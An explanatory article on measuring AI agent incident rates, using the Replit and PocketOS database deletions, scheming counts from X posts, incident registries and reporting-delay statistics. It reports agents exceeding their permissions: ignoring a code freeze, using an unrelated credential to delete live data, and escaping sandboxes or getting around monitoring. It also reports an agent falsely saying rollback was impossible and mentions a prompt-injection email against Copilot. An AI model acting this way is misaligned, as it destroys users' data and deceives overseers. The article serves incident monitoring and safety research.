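# Rates of AI agent incidents as an early warning sign

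## Why does a count of agent mishaps not show whether agents are becoming more dangerous?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by acting through tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or a payment account. While a chatbot only returns text, an agent can also search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services, so a wrong guess can delete a folder, as Live Science explained in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Several organisations now collect reports of such events, mostly from news stories.

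An incident rate is the number of mishaps divided by the amount of activity in which they could have happened, such as crashes per million miles driven. If agents had a rate like that, a rise in it might give early warning of worse accidents. So far the public mostly has counts, which can rise for reasons unrelated to how dangerous agents are.

### Two deletions

Replit sells a service on which people build software by describing what they want to an agent, a practice that programmers call vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who work in business software, had been building an app this way for nine days. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and SaaStr, in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, counted eleven separate warnings to the agent in capital letters. The agent went on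 changing code. Then, apparently after some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands and wiped 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. (The empty queries come partly from the agent's own explanation afterwards, which is generated text and weak evidence of a cause.)

At that time, Replit gave an app a single database for both development and live data, so a command run during development affected the real records. The freeze existed only as a request in the conversation, and according to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce one.

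The agent then generated a false statement that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Fortune reported that Lemkin still recovered the data by hand. Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out in *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and live use. Replit's current documentation page *Development and production* describes that arrangement for published apps.

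The second deletion, which took nine seconds, happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane. Its software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, where changes are tested before customers see them. When some login credentials did not match, the agent searched for an API token, a string of characters that proves a program has permission to act, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleting the storage volume that held the live database.

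Crane had made the token to add and remove web domains, but it had "blanket authority" over Railway's programming interface, as PC Gamer quoted him in *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used had no delay and required no confirmation. Crane and Railway disagree about who was at fault for the token's broad access. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Railway offered no way to limit a token to one kind of operation or one environment. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens could be limited to a single project and environment, but conceded that this option was not obvious when creating a token.

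The next day, a Saturday, customers of the rental firms came to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. The volume's backups seemed to have been deleted with it, so Crane used a three-month-old copy and rebuilt what he could from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that after about thirty hours he reached Railway's chief executive, whose team restored the data within half an hour. Railway had kept separate disaster backups off site. It has since put the 48-hour delay on every deletion.

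### Incidents and near misses

An agent incident here is an event in which an agent's action caused harm that the people running it did not intend. The PocketOS case qualifies even though the data was recovered, because the company's customers lost a day's normal business. The OECD's AI incident monitor applies much the same test. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* classes the event as an incident because "the harm is realized, not just potential".

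A near miss is an unintended or forbidden agent action that was blocked, was reversed, or happened to do no harm. In autumn 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and came back from lunch to a message that it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. This was a near miss, or very close to one, because Dropbox still had the files, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

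Baude's agent was hardly more careful than Crane's. The outcomes differed mostly because Baude had easy access to a working copy. If Railway's 48-hour delay had covered the older interface in April, the same command from Crane's agent would probably have produced a near miss too, and a list of incidents would have one fewer entry.

Real events are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. The Replit case is borderline because Lemkin got the records back, but the OECD's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* cites "permanent data loss" as a reason for classing it as an incident. An AI system writes these explanations, and this one is wrong on that point. Sometimes it is unclear whether an agent did anything at all. A Swedish reality series recently lost its finished season weeks before broadcast. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent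 had deleted it, while the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup, without ruling AI out. Digital Trends covered the dispute in *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. Two lists could reasonably differ on whether to include the event.

Counting events is also different from counting reports of them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the Replit deletion as one incident with five press reports. "Reported incidents" here means events that appear on a given list, however many articles covered each one.

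### What goes into the count

Turning a list of incidents into a rate requires two more quantities, exposure and the reporting share. Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which an incident could have happened. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It can be measured in units such as tasks, actions or hours. The choice matters a good deal, but this section uses tasks for now. The reporting share is the fraction of incidents that somebody notices and that then reach the count being used. An incident can go uncounted because nobody notices the missing records, or because the company that notices them keeps quiet.

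Write E for exposure, λ (lambda) for the incident rate, p for the reporting share and C for the number of reported incidents. Then

C = E × λ × p

The number of incidents on a list equals exposure (E) times the incident rate (λ) times the share of incidents reported. This is true by definition, because the rate is incidents divided by exposure. Mengesha and colleagues describe the same three factors in words when they warn that raw counts conflate them.

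Suppose that in one year agents carry out 100 million tasks and cause 2 incidents per million, or 200 in total. If one in ten is recorded, the count is 20. The next year agents carry out 500 million tasks and the rate falls to 1 per million, which makes 500 incidents. People have also become better at noticing and reporting them, so one in five is recorded and the count is 100. The count is five times as high and the actual number of incidents is two and a half times as high, even though the average task is half as likely to go wrong.

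Multiplying the growth factors (5 for use, ½ for the rate and 2 for reporting) gives 5. Many other combinations also give 5, and the table shows three of them alongside the worked example.

| | Tasks (E) | Incidents per million tasks (λ) | Incidents | Share reported (p) | Reported incidents (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 million | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Year 2, as in the example | 500 million | 1 | 500 | 20% | 100 |
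| Year 2, if only use had grown | 500 million | 2 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Year 2, if only the rate had risen | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Year 2, if only reporting had improved | 100 million | 2 | 200 | 50% | 100 |

The last column alone is not enough to tell these second years apart. In one of them, agents became five times as dangerous per task, while in another people only talked more about incidents. Michael Santoro, a management professor who advises a project on classifying AI incidents, argues similarly in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) that if reported harms double, the cause may be more frequent failures, better reporting, better detection or a doubling of deployment, and that each calls for a different policy.

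Dividing the count by exposure only partly solves the problem. In the worked example, 20 reports over 100 million tasks and 100 reports over 500 million tasks both come to 0.2 per million, even though the true rate has halved. Dividing C by E leaves λ × p, the true rate times the share of incidents reported, and the two can't be separated using C and E alone.

Comparing years partly solves this problem. If the share of incidents that get reported stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels when one year's figure is divided by the other's, so the trend in the reported rate matches the trend in the true rate, even though nobody knows the true rate in either year. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that comparisons over time are more reliable than single estimates. But this only works if the reporting share stays steady, and it would be surprising if people kept reporting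 deletions exactly as before after a case like PocketOS, where Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views.

The paper also works through a real case, with chatbots in place of agents. It estimates how many conversations in which users in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm included chatbot responses that encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. The estimate is 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, all conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from roughly 4 million to 12 million, so failures per conversation fell from 0.6 to about 0.33. A search of the AI Incident Database for the same kind of failure found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The number of database entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of failures rose by a factor of about 1.7 and the failure rate fell by nearly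 half.

I would not put much weight on the exact size of that fall.

The size of that fall is uncertain, though, because nobody observed the 4 million failures. The team took the proportion of bad responses from figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, assumed it held for every other chatbot, and multiplied it by the estimated number of conversations. The improvement in the rate is in effect OpenAI's own reported improvement, extended to its competitors. The paper's uncertainty model assigns 58.6% to "more use, less harm per use", 9.8% to both rising, and the remainder to the evidence being too weak to say.

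The rate λ depends on the permissions and safeguards around agents as well as on the agents themselves. When Replit split its databases and Railway delayed its deletions, both companies presumably lowered λ without altering any model. A falling rate can therefore mean that agents behave better or that safeguards have improved, and only a record of near misses as well as incidents would help distinguish the two.

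### Two jobs for a warning

People want a warning signal for two purposes, and one is to forecast total harm. An insurer setting premiums, or a cloud provider deciding how many engineers to keep on data recovery, needs to know how many incidents to expect, which is E × λ. They also need to know how bad the average incident is, because E × λ counts a lost syllabus and a lost company database equally. For them, the second year in the example is clearly worse, with 500 incidents to handle instead of 200. As long as λ is steady, they can forecast the number of incidents from growth in use alone. If the rate stays at 1 per million and use doubles again to a billion tasks, they should expect 1,000 incidents.

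The other job is to notice a change in the hazard, which λ measures. A developer that has just released a new model wants to know whether it looks for stray credentials more often than the old one did, and a regulator may want to know the same. Usage figures don't show this, because a worse model can be released in a month when use doesn't change. E × λ can also mislead, since in the example it rises while the hazard falls.

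Mengesha and colleagues suggest that limits on deployment or access may work best where growing exposure drives the harm, and that where harm per use drives it, the effort should go into fixing its cause. Someone who confuses the two could restrict a product that is getting safer, or see a small total and allow a product that is getting worse.

A forecaster also can't rely on the incident rate alone, because total incidents can rise while the rate falls. Use grew fivefold and the rate fell from 2 per million to 1, so incidents rose from 200 to 500. The rate would have had to fall to 0.4 per million to keep them at 200.

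## What do the public lists of agent incidents contain?

The number of reported incidents, C, is the only quantity in C = E × λ × p that anyone can look up, and it varies by list. Researchers in London collect screenshots posted on the social network X. A group of security specialists keeps a registry of published disclosures about agents. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on press reports.

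### Screenshots on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. People who catch an AI system misbehaving often post screenshots, so the Observatory's staff can learn of an incident without waiting for press coverage. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its first five months, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

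They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. An AI system is scheming if it works towards something its user or developer did not want and hides this. It is hard to establish both the misaligned goal and the concealment from a screenshot, so they count "scheming-related" behaviour, which requires only one of the two. Examples are openly ignoring an instruction and falsely reporting that a file was saved.

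A program found 3,391,950 posts on X that mentioned AI, contained either a word suggesting deception or an expression of shock or fear, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, then removed posts with no apparent connection to scheming, which left 183,420. The team calls these "transcripts" in its abstract, but elsewhere describes them as reports that "may or may not be credible". A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looks more like scheming, or something close to it, than like an ordinary mistake. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher, and merging those that described the same event left 698 incidents.

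About 0.4% of the already suspicious posts (698 of 183,420) yielded a separate incident. This is not an incident rate, because it doesn't account for how many tasks agents carried out.

The total is also sensitive to the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum, which the rubric allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a cut-off of 7 only 30. To check the scoring, two reviewers rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the model's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. The model therefore seems to score about as well as a person would, but 52 posts is a small test, and even careful people will disagree about whether some posts deserve a 4 or a 5.

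Only some entries on the resulting list are agent incidents as defined earlier. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran a command that destroyed a production system holding two and a half years of students' submitted work. At Amazon's cloud division, an agent called Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Other entries involve no tools and little obvious harm. For months, the chatbot Grok gave users invented ticket numbers and review queues for edits they had submitted.

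The scoring instructions also exclude ordinary errors, and require the model to assume an error when in doubt. An agent that wipes a folder because it misread a request should therefore stay off the list, even though the folder's owner loses just as much. This rule is hard to apply. In one listed case, Google's coding tool Antigravity misread a request to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that incapacity may explain the deletions and the outage better than scheming does.

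The team merged posts into incidents mostly with software, which grouped posts with similar wording, then groups that shared a product, a type of action and nearby dates. The team reviewed the larger groups separately and listed Claude Opus 4.6 as its tool. The largest group, counted as one incident, had 112 posts, all about an agent that bulk-deleted or archived the emails of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, while she was telling it to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents.

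However, the list counts five posts about Replit as five incidents. By the team's descriptions, two concern the deletion of more than 1,200 executives' records during a code freeze, two concern a later wipe of a codebase, and one is a round-up of mishaps with several agents. The deletion appears to be the July 2025 incident involving Jason Lemkin, which happened three months before the collection period began. The list seems to count it once in October and again in December, because it dates an event by the post about it. Errors like these are too few to matter much in a total of 698, but they mean that some of the growth in a given month may come from older incidents.

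### A fivefold rise, a fall and a record

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first month (2 a day) and 319 in the last (10 a day), 4.9 times as many. If the underlying daily rate had not changed, a gap this large would occur less than once in a billion tries, so the rise in the count is not due to chance.

To check whether people were simply posting more about AI, the team tracked two larger groups of posts over the same period. Posts that passed the first filter grew 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. Incidents grew much faster than either, rising from 0.21% to 0.61% of the filtered posts. This is decent evidence against the simplest explanation, that X users were just posting more about AI.

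The rise could have other explanations, because both comparisons count posts and neither counts agent use. OpenClaw appeared during those five months, as did several models better suited to work as agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Heavier use of agents could by itself explain the whole rise, even though general complaints about AI hardly changed, since those complaints cover much besides agents. Users may also have become more willing to attach a screenshot to a complaint. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use and changed reporting as possible explanations, alongside a stronger tendency to scheme. They write that estimating this tendency would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not, which can't be obtained from posts on X.

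The count reached a spring peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March, according to the Centre, and then fell. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) summarises findings that the Observatory shared with The Guardian, which show more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's number. June must then have had somewhere above 150, or five to six a day, about half the March peak. The average rose to a record 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Centre figures reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (November 2026), which quotes no later count.

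Agent use is unlikely to have halved between March and June, so something else must have lowered the count. The agents may have behaved better, people may have been less interested in posting about them, or the collection may have changed. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show why the count nearly doubled in July. That would be fast growth even for AI adoption, and a run of alarming news about agents that month could have led people to post more and to see more events as worth posting.

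Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that most of the cases from 2026, more than 1,600 by late August, came from software developers using AI at work. Most caused no significant harm, although the Observatory classes a growing proportion as more severe because of the degree of deception or misalignment. In one of the milder cases, at an Australian gym, an OpenClaw agent removed another member from the waiting list for a class so that its user got a place, and then could not put that person back. An office worker whose agent did something similar to a colleague's calendar might well not recognise it as an incident, or might not have an account on X to report it.

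### A registry of disclosures

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of published source, including incident databases, security advisories, companies' own disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. They looked for duplicates by shared identifiers, shared sources or quotations, matching companies and dates, and similar titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging duplicates removed 115 candidates and left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a passage from it that establishes the event. The statistics exclude another 52 leads that did not meet this requirement.

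A record in the registry can represent a single event, a whole attack campaign, or a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, and it counts once however many people were affected. Many records therefore involve no harm. In 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. The registry lists this as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer, whereas it lists the Replit deletion as realised harm.

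Whether an event involved harm depends largely on how it became public. The registry has 110 attacks or attempts seen in the wild and 92 "safety failures", which are mishaps with no attacker. Of these 202 records, 179 involve realised harm. The registry also has 199 disclosures of vulnerabilities and similar threats, mostly by researchers who reported them responsibly, and 86 research demonstrations. Only 5 of these 285 records involve realised harm.

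For most comparisons the team uses a narrower set of 336 records, in which a generative AI system took the action itself. This set excludes self-driving vehicles, cases where an AI system was only the target, and cases where a person acted on a system's bad advice. Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. This percentage depends heavily on who publishes. One independent research site supplies 75 of the records, and without them the share is 31%. Without the ten largest sources it is 40%. If security researchers published more reports in a given month, the share would fall even if agents did as much damage as before.

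In the registry, 54% of records involve realised harm among fully autonomous systems, which act without a person approving each step or delegating a particular task. The figure is 8% among approval-gated systems, which must ask for confirmation before a consequential action. This difference does not establish that removing the approval step makes harm almost seven times as likely, and the registry's own cells show where the gap comes from.

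| Records with realised harm | Approval-gated | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the wild and safety failures | 2 of 2 | 30 of 33 |
| Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations | 0 of 23 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The first two rows differ little between the two kinds of system. Nearly every real-world event did harm, and nearly every disclosure or demonstration did none. The totals differ because 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous systems are real-world events, compared with 2 of the 25 on approval-gated ones. Kumar and colleagues make the same point by recalculating the share of each group's records that involved harm as if every group had the full registry's mix of real-world events, disclosures and demonstrations. For the full registry, the adjusted shares are 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous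 ones and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The share no longer rises steadily with autonomy, though the figure for approval-gated systems is based on only two real-world events.

The 54% therefore doesn't measure the effect of autonomy, and the adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is harmless. Approval-gated systems may have few real-world events on the list because people refused the dangerous actions, and refusals rarely make the news. They may also have few because people gave them less to do, or because researchers found their approval prompts interesting to attack, which adds disclosures. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many tasks each kind of system carried out, which the registry doesn't record. Kumar and colleagues write, "Counts track who publishes", and rule out using the registry to estimate how often agents fail or to rank companies.

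They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could have affected which events they looked for and how they labelled them. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so this is a weaker check than independent labelling.

The registry is more useful for finding out what safety tests leave out. In all 1,054 of InjecAgent's test cases for agents, an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. The 92 safety failures had no attacker, so passing every InjecAgent case would not show a developer whether an agent might make the kind of mistake that emptied Crane's and Lemkin's databases.

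### Events in the press

The AI Incident Database covers harm from all kinds of AI, so agents make up a small part of it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database's editors added 148 entries from May through July 2026. It places 27 of them under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, 19 under errors in legal, journalistic and other formal records, and 11 under "agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse".

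Even those eleven are not all agent incidents in the sense used here. They include Summer Yue's emails and a trading bot linked to Grok that transferred $200,000 in tokens after a user sent a prompt in Morse code. They also include an operation that allegedly used Gemini to build phishing sites, a ransomware operator, and an extortionist who used AI to break into a cloud account. In the last three cases, the people running the AI intended the harm.

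Atherton, who edits the roundup, warns against reading clusters in it as a measure of how often something happens. He gives the example of Kosovo, where reports of manipulated media around an election led him to search the local press and then work backwards through earlier cases that had received little attention abroad. Judging by their titles, fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, more than the whole group for agents and cybersecurity. A chart of entries by topic would therefore suggest, implausibly, that Kosovo suffers more AI harm than agents cause worldwide.

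An entry's number shows when an editor added it, which can be years after the incident. The Yue case happened in February 2026 but entered the database in the May-to-July batch, and a few entries in that batch describe events from 2020 and 2021. Atherton held several agent cases from late July for the next roundup, because editors processed them after the cut-off. The Observatory's July surge and the database's July entries therefore cover different sets of events, even where the subject is the same. Growth in the total is also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database added just over sixty entries in June and July 2025, about 30 a month, against 49 a month in the 2026 batch. Some of that increase comes from Atherton's search of the Kosovo press, which produced fifteen entries, or about five a month.

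### One event, several counts

| | Loss of Control Observatory | Agent Incident Registry | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one entry stands for | An event that somebody showed in a post on X | A published event, attack campaign or vulnerability | An event with one or more public reports, mostly from the press |
| Who decides what goes in | A language model, by score | A human curator | Human editors |
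| Size | 698 in the first five months, over 1,600 in 2026 by late August | 487 from 2022 to 5 September 2026 | 148 new entries from May to July 2026, 11 of them on agents or cybersecurity |
| The Replit deletion | Apparently two entries | One entry | One entry with five press reports |

Adding these totals together would count some events more than once. The Yue case is in both the Observatory's data and the AI Incident Database, and the Agent Incident Registry takes some of its candidates from incident databases. Nobody has published a list of matching entries across the three sources that would let a reader remove the duplicates.

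Comparing the totals doesn't work either, because the two lists count different things. The Observatory lists more than 300 incidents in one month, and the AI Incident Database lists 11 in three months. Part of the gap probably comes from incidents the press missed, since Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. But many of those incidents are lies or small acts of disobedience that no newspaper would cover and that fall outside the definition of an agent incident, while the database's 11 include deliberate crimes that the Observatory's scoring instructions exclude.

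A count of entries also doesn't show how large each event was. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hundreds of agents reportedly took part, but the AI Incident Database has one entry for the event. The Observatory likewise has one entry for the gym member's lost place on a waiting list.

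A whole list of cases can also become a single incident in another list. The OECD's monitor groups news coverage into incidents. It picked up press reports about the Observatory's July figures and recorded more than 300 cases as one incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

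## How far do reporting habits distort the counts?

Measuring the reporting share, p, requires a complete record of incidents to compare with a public list. No such record exists for agents, but something close to one exists for self-driving cars. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage once a year, and penalises companies that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these crash reports with the self-driving cases in the AI Incident Database, which come mainly from the press.

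### Press coverage against mandatory crash reports

The comparison covers 85 months by the paper's count, ending in February 2025, but the start date it gives, January 2019, would make 74. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. That difference would not matter much if the press covered a steady fraction of crashes, because the two counts would still rise and fall together.

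The database's series and press coverage hardly moved together. Their Pearson correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means two series move together along a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises. Squaring the correlation shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in either series. Because press coverage can lag behind a crash, the team also shifted the database's series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with press coverage two months behind, and no shift gave a statistically significant correlation.

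The team also sorted each month into one of six phases that it had adapted from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. It did this separately for the press incidents and the crash reports. The two gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, but some matches would happen by luck, and the team put that share at 9.7%. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for luck by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

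κ = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, so knowing the phase in the press data would have been almost no help in predicting the phase in the crash data.

This failure is partly due to sparse press data. The database had no self-driving incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were classed as "no evidenced occurrence". No month of the crash reports fell into that phase, so these 46 could not match. Only 13 of the other 39 did. The two sources also differ in scope. The database covers incidents outside California, and some of its cases are not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Some of the mismatch would therefore remain even if the press covered every crash.

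Press attention may have pushed the press-based count up after one accident, even as the collisions of the company involved fell. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its collisions in the state's records then dropped to almost none. The press-based count was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, although the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

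Abraham and colleagues also calculated a rate per mile. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The fitted trend fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over four years, which would be a large improvement on an average of 1.67. But the p-value was 0.274, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the rate had not changed, random variation would still produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time.

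The data are therefore consistent with either a large improvement or none. The paper suggests that growing deployment, not growing risk, accounts for the number of incidents. That may well be right, but a p-value of 0.274 can't establish it. The rate also divides press-reported incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. Dividing California's own crash reports by the same miles would have avoided both the geographic mismatch and the effect of the press's choices about what to cover.

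The team learned more from reading the press reports than from counting them. After setting aside Tesla's cases, which involved human supervision, it could tell roughly when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise left. But the team did this in hindsight, and it assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe. An early-warning system can't assume that, because it is meant to detect changes for the worse.

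### How agent incidents get lost or bunched together

No rule like California's applies to agents, and their mistakes are often harder to see than a crash. A customer at a rental desk notices a missing booking, but an agent may copy a file it should not have opened without anyone finding out.

Nobody seems to have estimated how many agent incidents go unnoticed. Ordinary computer intrusions offer a rough comparison. In the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Just over half of the organisations discovered the intrusion themselves. When an outsider told them, the median was 25 days.

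Attackers who imitated legitimate administrators helped push these times up. An agent that oversteps often uses its user's own login, so its actions may look just as ordinary in the logs. But agents don't usually try to stay hidden, and people notice a deleted live database within minutes. Lists of agent incidents therefore probably contain too many deletions relative to harms that are harder to notice, such as leaked data or wrongly changed records.

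Companies that notice an incident may say little or nothing about it. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operator did not intend. This is close to the definition of an agent incident used here. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reported that the ledger had 59 cases as of 30 October 2026, all from July 2025 to September 2026. According to Manifold, the companies did not fully reveal 92% of the "core details" about the agents' setups, such as the model version and the system prompt. The company that published the incident fully explained the root cause in 24% of cases and named the exact model and version in 12%.

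Manifold has a commercial interest in making agents look poorly controlled, and 59 cases is a small sample. Still, if the 12% figure is roughly right, nobody could use public reports to compare models' incident rates, even with perfect usage figures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a related gap in incident reporting, which relies largely on public information and so leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning and browser history.

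More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, have proposed a scheme that would require participating companies to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). If companies adopt it, p will rise and so will the count, perhaps steeply, even if agents behave as before.

Companies may have a very large number of incidents they could disclose. Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". The cases include escapes from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and attempts to get around monitoring. Some happened in the real world and others in internal testing, where staff sometimes try to provoke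 misbehaviour. Some attempts failed, and most cases are not known to have caused harm.

Most of these would therefore be near misses or test results, not agent incidents. Dividing Manifold's 59 by, say, 20,000 would not show that the public hears of 0.3% of incidents, because the 59 are harmful actions and the 20,000 would include failed attempts in a laboratory. The total also depends on how much testing companies do. Mills notes that they carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and misbehaviour in 5% of 400,000 runs would produce 20,000 cases. Her report is decent evidence that companies hold many records that no public list includes, but it doesn't show what share of incidents is reported.

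Press attention affects which published cases reach an incident list, and the list can in turn attract more press attention. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post from the AI Incident Database that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian ran a headline about a "study" that had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Articles like that can lead journalists to look for more cases, which then enter the database.

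The OECD's incident monitor can count the same event more than once if news coverage continues for long. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days after it first appears, and later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The software compares new entries with existing ones before adding them, which should catch some duplicates, but a story covered for a month still has more chances to become several entries than one covered for a day.

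Disclosures also come in batches. Within about a week in September 2026, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, accessed US government websites and breached an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency, Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly attributed the slow pace to the need to search "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to review its tests, and it found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real systems.

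A chart by date of disclosure would show a surge that month, mostly because that was when companies searched their logs. Searches by people who compile lists create similar surges, as the search of the Kosovo press did. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 entries from February to April, while its editor was likewise looking for older cases it had missed.

### Dividing old incidents by new activity

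Delayed disclosure causes a further error when agent activity is growing quickly. In Manifold's ledger, the median time from an agent's first action in an incident to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Suppose agents carried out 900 million tasks in the latest month and their activity doubles every 120 days. Seventy days earlier, the monthly figure was 900 million / 2^(70/120), or about 600 million. If those tasks caused 600 incidents, the rate was 1 per million. If companies disclose those incidents now and someone divides them by the latest month's 900 million tasks, the result is 0.67 per million, a third too low.

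In general, a delay of d makes the result too low by a factor of 2^(d/T), where T is the time that activity takes to double. The table uses a doubling time of 120 days and several different delays.

| Delay | Where a delay of this length occurs | Activity at the time, as a share of today's | Error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Median time before anyone noticed an ordinary intrusion | 92% | 8% too low |
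| 70 days | Median time to disclosure in Manifold's ledger | 67% | 33% too low |
| 84 days | OpenAI's notice to the Australian agency | 62% | 38% too low |
| 170 days | Mean delay in press reports of self-driving incidents | 37% | 63% too low |

If the delay and the growth in activity both stay the same, every month's rate is too low by the same proportion and the trend is still correct. But delays may well shrink. If companies began to disclose after 14 days instead of 70, the calculated rate would rise from 67% to 92% of its true value. That 38% increase could easily be mistaken for an early warning, even though the agents had not changed.

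Using the activity on the date of the incident, not the date of disclosure, removes this error. But it also makes the latest months look safer than they were, because many recent incidents are not public yet.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with recent infections and correct for it by nowcasting. They use past cases to estimate what fraction of reports arrives within a given time, then scale up the recent counts. With a median delay of 70 days, about half of the incidents that happened 70 days ago should be public, so 12 known incidents from that time would suggest a total of about 24. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the last six months of their self-driving data and the last four months of their deepfake data in this way.

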